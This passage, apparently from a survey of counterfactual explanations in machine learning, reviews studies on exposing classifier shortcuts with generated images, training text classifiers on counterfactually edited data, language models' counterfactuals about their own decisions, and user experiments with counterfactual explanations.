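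The two classes differ in the granulosa cells around the egg cell. A primordial follicle has a single flattened layer of them, and a growing follicle has at least one more layer. Growing follicles also tend to be much larger, so size predicts the class well even though it doesn't define the class.

In 2023, Bender and colleagues started with about 1,600 labelled follicles and a detector that had high test accuracy. They first made heat maps of the pixels that supported the detector's decisions. The maps did not show the pattern a biologist would expect, which suggested that the detector used some other strategy. They did not reveal which one, because a heat map marks places in an image and a property like size has no particular place.

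To make counterfactuals easier to generate, the researchers then blacked out the surroundings of each follicle and trained a new classifier on the masked images. Its counterfactuals turned primordial follicles into growing ones by enlarging them, without adding granulosa cells. This exposed a shortcut only in the new classifier, though the original detector may well have learned the same one.

The search did nothing to make the counterfactuals diverse, but they still exposed the shortcut because changing the size was an easy way to change the decision.

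In each of three repair rounds, a person judged 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards, when the search turned a growing follicle into a primordial one, it tried to remove granulosa cells. Bender and colleagues had no test data without the correlation, so they could only show example images.

Bender and colleagues measured the repair in 2025 on a dataset of 1,507 images, which they also published. It contains four uneven groups:

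| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule that looked only at size would classify 1,235 of these images (82%) correctly, but its average group accuracy would be 50%. The uncorrected classifier had an average group accuracy of 65.9%, which suggests that it relied heavily on size but also used other information. CFKD raised this to 83.9%, a Gain of 53%. The next best method, RR-ClArC, reached 79.8%, followed by GroupDRO at 79.2%, P-ClArC at 76.6% and DFR at 73.3%. As in 2023, the example counterfactuals altered the follicle's size before correction and its inner granulosa cells afterward.

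CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC may depend on very few images. The main text does not give the size of the test groups, but the smallest group has 117 images in total. If the researchers set aside a fifth of those for testing, each additional correct answer in that group would raise the average by about one point, so four would account for the whole lead. The main text also doesn't specify whether a person or a program judged the follicles.

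Unlike a copyright tag, size is a real biological sign of a follicle's development, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge. Relying on it is still a flaw because of how toxicologists define the classes and use the counts. If a chemical stunted growing follicles, for example, a classifier that relied on size would count them as primordial and misreport the chemical's effect.

### Ranking thousands of directions

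A person discovered the role of follicle size by comparing images. DiDAE can search more systematically, editing an image along one direction of a dictionary at a time. For ordinary photographs, Bender and colleagues (2026) used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from OpenAI's image model CLIP.

Researchers often interpret such a direction by looking at the images in which it is most active. This suggests what the direction represents, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. DiDAE's ranking mode tests that in five steps:

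1. **Approximate the classifier.** For each image i, let yᵢ be the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two classes, and let aᵢ be the image's coefficients in the dictionary. DiDAE finds the weights β and the constant b that minimise

   (1/N) Σᵢ (β·aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

The last term pushes most weights to exactly zero. The directions with nonzero weights become candidates.
2. **Screen the edits.** Let P be the approximate score of an image and gₖ the change in that score for each unit moved along direction k. The approximate decision flips after a step of −P/gₖ. DiDAE skips the edit if this step would take the coefficient outside the range found in real images.
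3. **Generate the image** for each remaining edit.
4. **Run the real classifier** on the generated image to see whether the decision changes.
5. **Encode the generated image** and check that the intended coefficient moved in the intended direction.

For example, if P is 2 and gₖ is −0.5, the approximate decision flips when the coefficient rises by 4. DiDAE generates the image if the coefficient can rise by 5 within its usual range, but not if it can rise by only 3.

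A flip that passes all the checks is verified, and DiDAE ranks the directions by their number of verified flips. The developer receives a short list of directions, with pairs of images for each, and judges which ones are shortcuts.

The screen can miss shortcuts when a photograph contains two that are each enough to determine the decision. DiDAE then skips both edits, though it can still find these shortcuts in photographs that contain only one of them.

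### Tests with a known answer

Before relying on such a ranking, we need to check whether it finds a known shortcut. Bender and colleagues tested this with photographs of fireboats and lifeboats from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Neuhaus and colleagues had reported in 2023 that image classifiers use the water jet as a sign of a fireboat.

A classifier trained on all the photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, so there was almost nothing to repair. The researchers therefore strengthened the shortcut by keeping fireboat photos in the training data only if the dictionary's water-jet direction was active, and lifeboat photos only if it was inactive. This left 1,406 training images. They did not change the test images.

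The water jet direction ranked first. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips, but only 109 of the generated images changed the real classifier's decision, and 92 passed the final check. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", had the second-most predicted flips, 309, but only four were verified. A ranking based on the approximation alone would have greatly overstated its importance.

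One round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy improved most on images without a water jet, where the shortcut had done the most harm. It rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those images and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet.

This test is easier than finding a natural shortcut. The researchers selected the training images using the same direction that the ranking later had to recover, so the shortcut was certain to match an entry in the dictionary. They describe the result as a check of the ranking, not a discovery. A natural shortcut may be spread over many directions or missing from the dictionary.

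They tested the ranking on two further datasets:

- **Sparse Numbers** consists of artificial images that each show between one and eight three-digit numbers. The classifier has to detect 128, and the researchers made 713 a shortcut for it. These two numbers took the top two places among about 1,000 directions, and no other direction had a verified flip. Repair raised average group accuracy from 74% to 87%.
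- **NICO++** contains photographs of animals in different surroundings. The classifier distinguishes crocodiles from lizards and uses the surroundings as a shortcut. Here DiDAE changed two directions together, for instance to replace rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard. Two pairs of directions that concerned the animal ranked above three that concerned the surroundings. Repair raised average group accuracy from 57% to 64%.

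The Gain on NICO++ was 16.3%, compared with 10.7% for RR-ClArC, the best of four rival methods. Most of the errors therefore remained, even though the ranking had identified the surroundings.

### Rail tracks and freight cars

For a test on unaltered data, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars, using 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each. The classifier was a linear layer on DINOv3, a foundation model, and the dictionary came from CLIP, so the ranking can be applied to a classifier that doesn't share the dictionary's features.

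Only four of the 6,144 directions had any verified flips. The first was called "bin", but the image pairs showed that it changed the body of the car, a legitimate reason for the decision. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. The direction most prominent in the photographs represented trains in general and did not help explain the decision.

The list included relevant features and two suspected shortcuts, graffiti and tracks, which is more than a single counterfactual would normally reveal. The evidence is stronger for graffiti, because Neuhaus and colleagues had independently reported it as a spurious feature of freight cars, while nobody had reported the tracks before.

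After one round of CFKD on the tracks direction, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%. The number of errors behind this figure is tiny. Among the photographs with tracks, the original classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting the one freight car would add

1/28 × 1/4 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

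and correcting the passenger car would add about 1.5 points. The entire improvement was 0.8 points, less than the effect of either photograph.

Another problem is that the tracks direction did more than add rails to the generated images. It produced a central view down a receding track and often removed the car. The classifier then labelled the empty track a freight car. But the classifier has only two possible answers, so this result only shows which one it gives when there is no car. It doesn't show that tracks would override the sight of a passenger car.

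DiDAE's final check can't rule this out because it only confirms that the intended coefficient moved, without checking whether the rest of the scene stayed the same. The images could also introduce wrong labels during repair. CFKD gives a false counterfactual the label of the original image, so an empty track generated from a passenger car would enter the training data labelled as a passenger car unless a filter removed it.

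Bender and colleagues acknowledge that many edits on ImageNet recompose the whole scene. They suggest this happens because photographs of trains vary so much that the image generator has to jump between different kinds of scene, whereas faces vary more smoothly. They have not tested this explanation.

The paper's first author judged which directions were spurious for both ImageNet classifiers. That judgment was probably uncontroversial for the water jet, but a second judge might disagree about a direction that adds tracks, changes the viewpoint and removes the car.

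### How to confirm a suspicion

Counterfactuals can show that a classifier responds to a feature in generated images, but the feature may rarely mislead it on real ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests text classifiers on both real and edited texts. It first looks for word patterns that correlate with a label and confirms each correlation on a separate part of the data. It then examines real texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly give these texts the associated label more often. Only patterns that pass this test go on to a counterfactual test, in which a language model removes the pattern while preserving the meaning that determines the label.

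These checks matter because models do not use every correlation in their training data. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the program confirmed that one language model used nine of ten patterns, but it confirmed only six for another model. In movie reviews, it found patterns correlated with sentiment but no sign that the model used them, and trying to remove their influence did not help.

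In the freight-car case, the most important real images are those of passenger cars on visible tracks. If the classifier treats tracks as a sign of a freight car, it should often misclassify these images. It misclassified one of 17, but 17 images are too few to show whether it relies on tracks. More such photographs would be a better test than more counterfactuals.

Such photographs may be hard to obtain in medicine. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes a September 2026 experiment that used generated images instead. It tested whether classifiers that detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, rely on the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers changed the view in generated images and measured how often the diagnosis changed. Under the strongest bias in the training data, the change rate was 0.593. Adding images with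 altered views to the training data reduced it to 0.115, while duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis did not keep the reliance on view near its unbiased level. The researchers chose which shortcut to test and varied the strength of the bias themselves, so the experiment shows how to confirm and repair a suspected shortcut but not how to discover one.

An edit can also expose a natural shortcut by failing to change the decision. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still detected medical support devices on chest X-rays after an image generator had removed them. The classifier had probably learned to predict devices from signs of pleural effusion, because patients with the disease often had them. After retraining with generated images, it no longer detected the removed device. A method that keeps only the edits that change the decision would discard the image that revealed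 this flaw.

### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

The most thorough independent case comes from dermatology. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. For each photograph, they generated one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Any change that the image generator makes to every image appears in both versions, so comparing them avoids mistaking a side effect of the generator for a reason behind the classifier's decision.

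Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images in a randomised, blinded procedure and recorded which features differed. Darker lesion pigmentation, which doctors also use, was the most common difference for all five classifiers. The dermatologists also found differences in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which DeGrave and colleagues call potentially undesirable influences.

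As with Russell's law students, the variety came from examining many cases. But a single pair of images could differ in several features at once, so it did not show how much each feature contributed or whether the features had to change together.

The counts are also only a rough guide to importance. A feature may appear often because it is relevant to many photographs, and a dermatologist may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier. A suspicious feature also isn't necessarily a shortcut. The texture of the surrounding skin might reflect sun damage, which is related to melanoma risk, whereas colour balance can depend only on the camera and the lighting.

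## Experiments on text: varied edits and what models learn from them

The dermatologists could judge changed photographs but needed an image generator to make them, whereas anyone who can write can edit a sentence. Researchers who work on text classifiers have therefore collected thousands of human-written edits, sorted them by type and tested whether a model learns more from a varied collection.

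Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in 2020. People change a text as little as possible so that its correct label changes, and a model then trains on both versions. Many researchers now use programs to make the edits. These edits have to change the correct label, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to change a particular model's decision. The two differ whenever the model gets the edited text wrong.

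### What a model learns from one pair

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the first, so the label is "entailment". If an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking", the label becomes "contradiction".

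Suppose a simple classifier trains on only these two examples and weights each word of the second sentence by how often it occurs with each label. "Two", "children" and "lady" occur once with each label, so their weights are zero and the classifier relies on the verb alone. This is useful if one of the unchanged words was a shortcut, but the number of children matters too. If the second sentence mentions three children eating, the correct label is "contradiction", but the classifier predicts "entailment" because of the word "eating".

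Edits that leave the label unchanged instead teach a model to ignore whatever changed. "The two children near the lady are awake" and "The two children near the lady are not asleep" both follow from the first sentence. A model trained on both learns that the word "not" doesn't by itself indicate a contradiction. The false counterfactuals in CFKD, such as the blond man who keeps the label "blond", do the same for images.

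Veitch and colleagues gave a formal definition of this kind of invariance in 2021. Let Z be a feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text we would have seen if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps for texts that have zero probability of occurring. In the example, Z records whether the sentence contains a negation word, and the two values give the versions with "awake" and "not asleep". The definition covers every possible text, so training on a limited number of pairs can encourage the invariance but can't guarantee it.

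### Why edits to one feature can hide another

Joshi and He analyse the problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature varies around an average of y·μ with a variance of 1, where μ differs between features. Some features are relevant and keep this relationship in new data, while the others are shortcuts and lose it. Joshi and He set the strength of each group, measured as the sum of its squared μ values, to 1.

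An ideal edit moves the relevant features to the average of the other class and leaves the shortcuts alone. But suppose the editors change only some of the relevant features, which together have strength a. The model that minimises the squared error then has the following weights, as multiples of each feature's μ:

| Training data | Relevant features that editors change | Other relevant features | Shortcuts |
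|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Edits to all relevant features | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| Edits to some relevant features | 1/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model ignores the shortcuts, but it also ignores every relevant feature that the editors did not change. Both kinds of feature now occur equally often with either label, so the training data does not distinguish between them.

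To measure the damage, Joshi and He compare each model's output with that of the ideal model on new data, where the shortcuts no longer predict the label. The average squared difference is 1/6 without edits. They conclude that partial edits make the model worse than no edits if a is below about 0.77. However, their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and the unedited relevant features, which exists because both depend on the label. If we include it, the error with partial edits is

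(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

This exceeds 1/6 only if a is below 1/2. Their conclusion that partial edits can backfire still holds, but over a narrower range. If the editors change features with a quarter of the relevant strength, the error is 0.3, almost twice as high as without edits.

The threshold also depends on how strong the shortcuts are. If their strength is s instead of 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). If the shortcuts are three times as strong as the relevant features, edits reduce the error once they cover more than a quarter of the relevant strength.

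### Training on one type of edit

Joshi and He then looked for this effect in real data. They took the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, and sorted them into six types. People had often replaced words or phrases, but edits to negation and number words made up only 8% of the sorted data.

For each of the three most common types, they trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested every model on all six types of edit, with these accuracies in percent:

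| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Number word | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit but usually hurt performance on other types. Phrase replacement was an exception, probably because it covers many kinds of change.

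Some of the harm depended on which examples the researchers drew. When they averaged over five different samples, the model trained on word replacements beat the baseline on all six types. The model trained on insertions still did much worse than the baseline on negation, at 57.8% compared with 66.8%.

Unedited examples also protect against the effect. When Joshi and He used 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edited, the model trained on insertions did as well on negation as the baseline. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, while negation edits slightly reduced it on two. The danger is therefore greatest when edits of one type make up a large part of the training data.

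### More types at the same training size

To test the effect of variety directly, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types. They started with insertions alone and added one type at a time until all six were present. They tested each model on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from other kinds of writing. Accuracy rose as the number of types increased, and the model trained on all six did better than one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. They plot these results but don't list the exact accuracies.

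Because the number of examples stayed the same, the improvement can't come from more data. But insertions transferred worst in the earlier test, so some of the improvement may come from replacing them with more useful edits. Repeating the experiment with the edit types in a different order would separate the two explanations.

The experiment varied the edits across the training set, but each original text had only one edited version. It therefore supports collecting different changes from many texts, as CFKD can do with many images, but doesn't show that a developer needs several counterfactuals for the same input.

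Adding more edits did not bring more benefit. On MNLI, edited SNLI data beat the same number of ordinary examples only below about 2,000 training examples, and above that ordinary examples were better. On BoolQ, the two were about equal at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited data worsened results on a second question-answering dataset. Joshi and He suspect that people keep making the same few kinds of edit, while each new ordinary example can bring in different features. Comparing equal numbers is fair because writing an edit costs about as much as writing a new example, according to work they cite by Bowman and colleagues.

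Repetitive edits can also strengthen a shortcut. People often turned an entailment into a contradiction by adding a word like "not". Joshi and He tested the models on examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. In one such test, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

### Programs that make more varied edits

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to get more varied edits by giving the editor new material. For each text, a program searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble it but would have a different label. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then edits the original using words from those sentences. In a film review that complains about "affected" actors, GPT-3 alone changed the word to "unaffected", whereas the full method produced "professional".

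The researchers added 1,700 edited reviews to a set of film reviews and trained a classifier to tell positive from negative ones. The table shows its accuracy on three other datasets:

| Added to the training data | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| More ordinary reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| Edits by people | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
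| Edits by GPT-3 alone | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Edits by CORE | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative, since the same language model made both sets of edits. The retrieved words raised accuracy by more than two points on two datasets and made little difference on the third. On natural language inference, they helped most on HANS, a test of whether models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Accuracy there was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with edits by GPT-3 alone and 72.6% with CORE.

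CORE's edits were more varied in type than those of GPT-3 alone. Negation made up about 7% of its edits for natural language inference, compared with 15% for GPT-3, and single-word replacements fell from 23% to 12%. But the diversity score that Dixit and colleagues report measures how much each edited review differs from its original, not how much the edits differ from one another. CORE made much larger changes than people did, so its advantage could come partly from the size of the edits. The edits helped even though about 40% of those the researchers checked had the wrong label.

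Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, made larger edits on purpose. They used two copies of the language model GPT-2, one trained further on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. To reverse the sentiment of a sentence from a review, they had the copy trained on the opposite sentiment rewrite it. The new sentence had to mention the same things as the original, such as the plot or the actors, but could otherwise differ freely.

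In one comparison, every training set had 8,173 sentences, and 2,203 of them were edited in all sets except the baseline. The version of the method that keeps the neutral opening of each sentence reached 78.7% on tweets, 94.8% on Yelp reviews and 91.9% on Amazon reviews. The better of two programs that make minimal edits reached 77.6%, 94.2% and 91.0%, and training without edits gave 77.9%, 94.7% and 90.4%. The method's improvements were small, and edits by people did better on tweets, at 80.3%.

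Variety probably does not explain these results. Howard and colleagues measured the share of distinct word pairs in the edited texts, a common measure of diversity. Their edits scored 0.45, while the two programs that make minimal edits scored at least 0.56. Howard and colleagues' edits were more fluent, though, which may have helped. The size of the edits alone does not explain the results either, since rewriting without the requirement to mention the same things did worse on nearly every test. In a sample that Howard and colleagues checked, only about half of the edits changed the sentiment as intended.

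They also ran one of the few experiments with several edits of the same text. They rewrote the original sentences a second time, requiring related concepts in place of the original ones. Training on both sets of rewrites raised accuracy on two collections of human-edited reviews, from 90.9% to 91.9% on one and from 95.0% to 96.0% on the other. Accuracy on tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews stayed the same or fell slightly. The second set also made the training data larger, so the improvement on edited reviews may not come from variety.

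### Edits by newer language models

Newer language models make it easy to generate many edits, but most recent studies have not focused on how varied those edits are. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models edit texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, then trained a multilingual classifier on the results. The effects on accuracy and robustness were mixed. One reason may be that the extra languages added little variety, since the models changed similar words in English, German and Spanish. Many edits also failed to change the classifier's decision. Only 34% to 51% did so on natural language inference, compared with 73% to 92% on topic classification.

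Feedback can reduce such failures. In Wang, Wang and Feldhus's *iFlip* (2026), a language model edits a text, a program checks whether the classifier's decision has changed, and the model tries again if it has not. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, written feedback raised the success rate on news articles to 90%, compared with 42% to 64% for three earlier methods. The researchers also report that training on these edits improved a classifier, and that better edits improved it more. But the search stops at the first success, so it produces only one counterfactual per text.

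*SALAD* (2025) also uses a language model to make small edits that change the label. It directs the edits to the parts of speech that matter most for accuracy, which could narrow the range of changes. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have given little attention to using edited data to train large language models themselves.

These studies don't repeat the key comparison, which increases the types of edit while keeping the training set the same size, so it is unclear whether variety still helps. Joshi and He's results give some reason to expect less benefit for stronger models. BERT, the older model, scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on edited SNLI data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model may already use the features that these edits emphasise, though more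 varied edits might still teach it something new.

### Language models' counterfactuals for their own decisions

A user can also ask a language model how an input would have to differ for the model to change its decision. The user can easily check the answer by giving the changed input to the same model in a new conversation and seeing whether the decision changes.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven open models and six datasets. When simply asked for a counterfactual, six of the models gave valid ones for short film reviews at least 84% of the time, but no model exceeded 13% on school mathematics problems. The researchers also asked each model to name the parts of the text behind its answer and then change only those. On the mathematics problems, this raised Mistral Small's success rate from 0% to over 70%,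 while the other six models stayed at 10% or below.

In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which gives 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. Llama changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, and then answered 26 when given the new problem. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

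The new conversation is essential. With the simple request, Mistral Small's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier exchange remained visible, presumably because that exchange contained the answer it was supposed to give.

A valid counterfactual may still change far more than necessary. With ordinary text, nobody can check every possible edit to find the smallest one that changes the model's prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore used small tables described in words. In one, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could get a prediction for all 1,920 combinations and find the one nearest to the original that had the opposite prediction.

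They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, 97% of the answers on the income data were valid on average. But across all three datasets, only 3% were the smallest possible change. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest values for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. These values change the decision but don't show which feature mattered.

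When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Validity on the income data fell to 36%, and only 15% of answers across the datasets were exactly right. The best result for any model on any dataset was 32%.

The models' decisions were fairly stable, and o3 could compare distances without error, so neither unstable decisions nor faulty comparisons explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no attempt by the model to predict its own decision. It often treated the decision as some other model's. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

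Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models produced valid counterfactuals more often. Across ten open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, tested on film reviews and natural language inference, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that were valid. On film reviews, that share, averaged across three ways of asking, was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. In a test by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models did better.

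This does not contradict the results on the small tables, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text a counterfactual preserved, not whether a smaller change would have worked. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at finding valid, minimal changes. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

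Even a high rate of valid counterfactuals can mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. A language model can turn a negative review into a positive one because it has learned how people write positive reviews. If it also classifies reviews well, its decision will change whether or not it relies on a shortcut. Kalyvas and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to name the important words first and then change only those. The edits more closely matched the words people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's decision less consistently.

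## Studies with people

A program can count how often a counterfactual changes a decision, but researchers need experiments with people to find out whether anyone can use it. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) put the number of counterfactual methods at over 100 and found that researchers had tested only about 7% of them on users. Even fewer studies test whether several counterfactuals help users more than one does.

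### One counterfactual or 23

The most direct comparison is in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023). Bove recruited 112 people aged 19 to 39 who knew little about AI or finance, and analysed the answers of 109. They all read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer who had applied for a loan to furnish a flat. A model trained on the German credit dataset had classified Swann as insufficiently solvent, and DiCE generated counterfactuals that each changed at most two features.

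Each person saw one of three screens, chosen at random. The first showed a single counterfactual. The second showed 23, each on its own card, with a search bar and a sorting button. The third added tools for comparing the 23 cards. It displayed old and new values together, rated how feasible each change was, and let people filter the cards.

Bove measured understanding with seven statements about a counterfactual that appeared on all three screens. People had to say, for example, whether the model would have approved the loan if its term had been ten months shorter.

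| | One counterfactual | 23 counterfactuals | 23 with comparison tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average satisfaction rating | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who wrote that they were satisfied | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| People who complained of complexity | 9 | 17 | 17 |

People who saw 23 counterfactuals gave almost one more correct answer, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance. Satisfaction rose significantly only on the screen with comparison tools, and that screen was not significantly better than the plain 23 cards for either correct answers or satisfaction. The conference paper on the experiment, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, reports that the additional examples also raised satisfaction, but the figures in the thesis don't support this for the plain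 cards.

The gain in understanding is narrow because the seven statements concerned a counterfactual that everybody had seen. People did not need the other 22 cards to answer them, though those cards may have helped by making the format clear. Eleven people who saw a single card felt that the screen contained no explanation, compared with two on each of the other screens. Nobody had to predict the model's decision about another applicant, which would have tested what people had learned about the model.

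The written answers also show that fifteen people who saw 23 cards mistakenly thought they could combine changes from different cards. One advised Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although these changes came from three cards and each was enough on its own. Following that advice would have taken far more effort than necessary, and it might not have worked, since two changes that each secure approval can fail together if the model's factors interact.

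Bove called the examples "plural" instead of "diverse" because the study did not measure how much they differed. The study therefore doesn't show whether three well-chosen counterfactuals would work as well as 23. Bove recommends testing smaller sets.

### Two counterfactuals as advice

People can understand an explanation and still choose badly with it, so Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, measured decisions. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship, and chose courses for each student to take before reapplying. The goal was to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The program that generated the explanations had no access to the course timetable, just as a bank knows little about an applicant's life.

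The first experiment, with 100 people, compared a single counterfactual with reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Acceptance rates were almost equal, at 78.5% and 77.2%. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, students whose counsellors had seen the counterfactual were accepted slightly sooner, after 2.00 semesters instead of 2.08. When the timetable did not suit the counterfactual, they needed 2.90 semesters, compared with 2.47 for reason codes. There was a faster combination of courses, but most people followed the counterfactual closely and missed it.

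In a later experiment with 102 people, Upadhyay and colleagues compared two counterfactuals with reason codes. The two counterfactuals led to more acceptances, but acceptance still came later when the timetable was unfavourable. A second counterfactual seems to have helped people find a plan that worked, though they still seem to have relied on the plans they were shown. This evidence is indirect, because no experiment compared two counterfactuals with one.

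The result may also depend on the model, which was a logistic regression. It adds up weighted skills, so a ranking of skills shows much of how it works. A ranking would be less useful for our bank, where paying off debt helps only people who earn enough.

### A range instead of a list

Another way to give more information is to replace a counterfactual's exact values with ranges. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this with 252 people and a model that approved or rejected loans. Some participants saw exact values, such as an income of $854. Others saw a range for every feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, with a guarantee that the model would approve any application whose values all fell within the ranges.

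Participants answered 12 questions. They had to identify a change that would secure approval, predict the decision on a new application, and say which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection. The average score was 9.24 when explanations gave ranges and 5.46 when they gave exact values. The type of explanation accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained, which is a very large effect. Participants did not take longer to answer with ranges.

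Some of this advantage comes from the questions people were asked. An exact value doesn't show how far a feature can move before the decision changes, so people who saw only exact values had to guess. Of the 125 people in that group, 45 said they judged applications by how close each one was to the counterfactual. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Mothilal and colleagues used in place of a person worked in roughly the same way, and both can go wrong for the same reason.

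Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found much weaker effects. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, and the others received importance scores, exact counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges. When people could see both the model's prediction and the explanation, the group given ranges estimated prices more accurately than the group given no explanation. Exact counterfactuals brought no significant improvement.

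Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. When participants predicted the model's output for new houses without an explanation in front of them, all four groups did about equally well. VanNostrand and colleagues' participants had an explanation on screen for each question. This may be why the two studies disagree, since people can read a range correctly without learning how the model treats other cases.

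Neither study varied the number of separate routes. A range such as "£45,000 or more" saves an applicant from reading three cards with slightly different incomes, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that paying off debt would also work. A diverse set would show that other route, and an explanation could combine the two approaches by giving one range for each route.

### Satisfaction, prediction and decisions

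These experiments measure different things, and their results often differ. In Upadhyay and colleagues' first experiment, 74% of people preferred the counterfactual, even though reason codes led to equal or better plans overall when the timetable was unfavourable. Cau (2025) reports the reverse for loan decisions made with AI advice. People found counterfactuals less understandable but decided more accurately with them.

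People can also misjudge how well they understand a system. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who saw contrastive rules reported understanding a system better, but were no better at predicting what it would do and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably making them more confident.

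Self-reports are still informative. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, people's stated understanding and the confidence of their answers together explained about a quarter of the variation in their scores. But self-reports are a poor test of whether an explanation is sufficient. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether single counterfactuals had "sufficient detail". An applicant who hears only about income may well say yes, because they don't know what has been left out.

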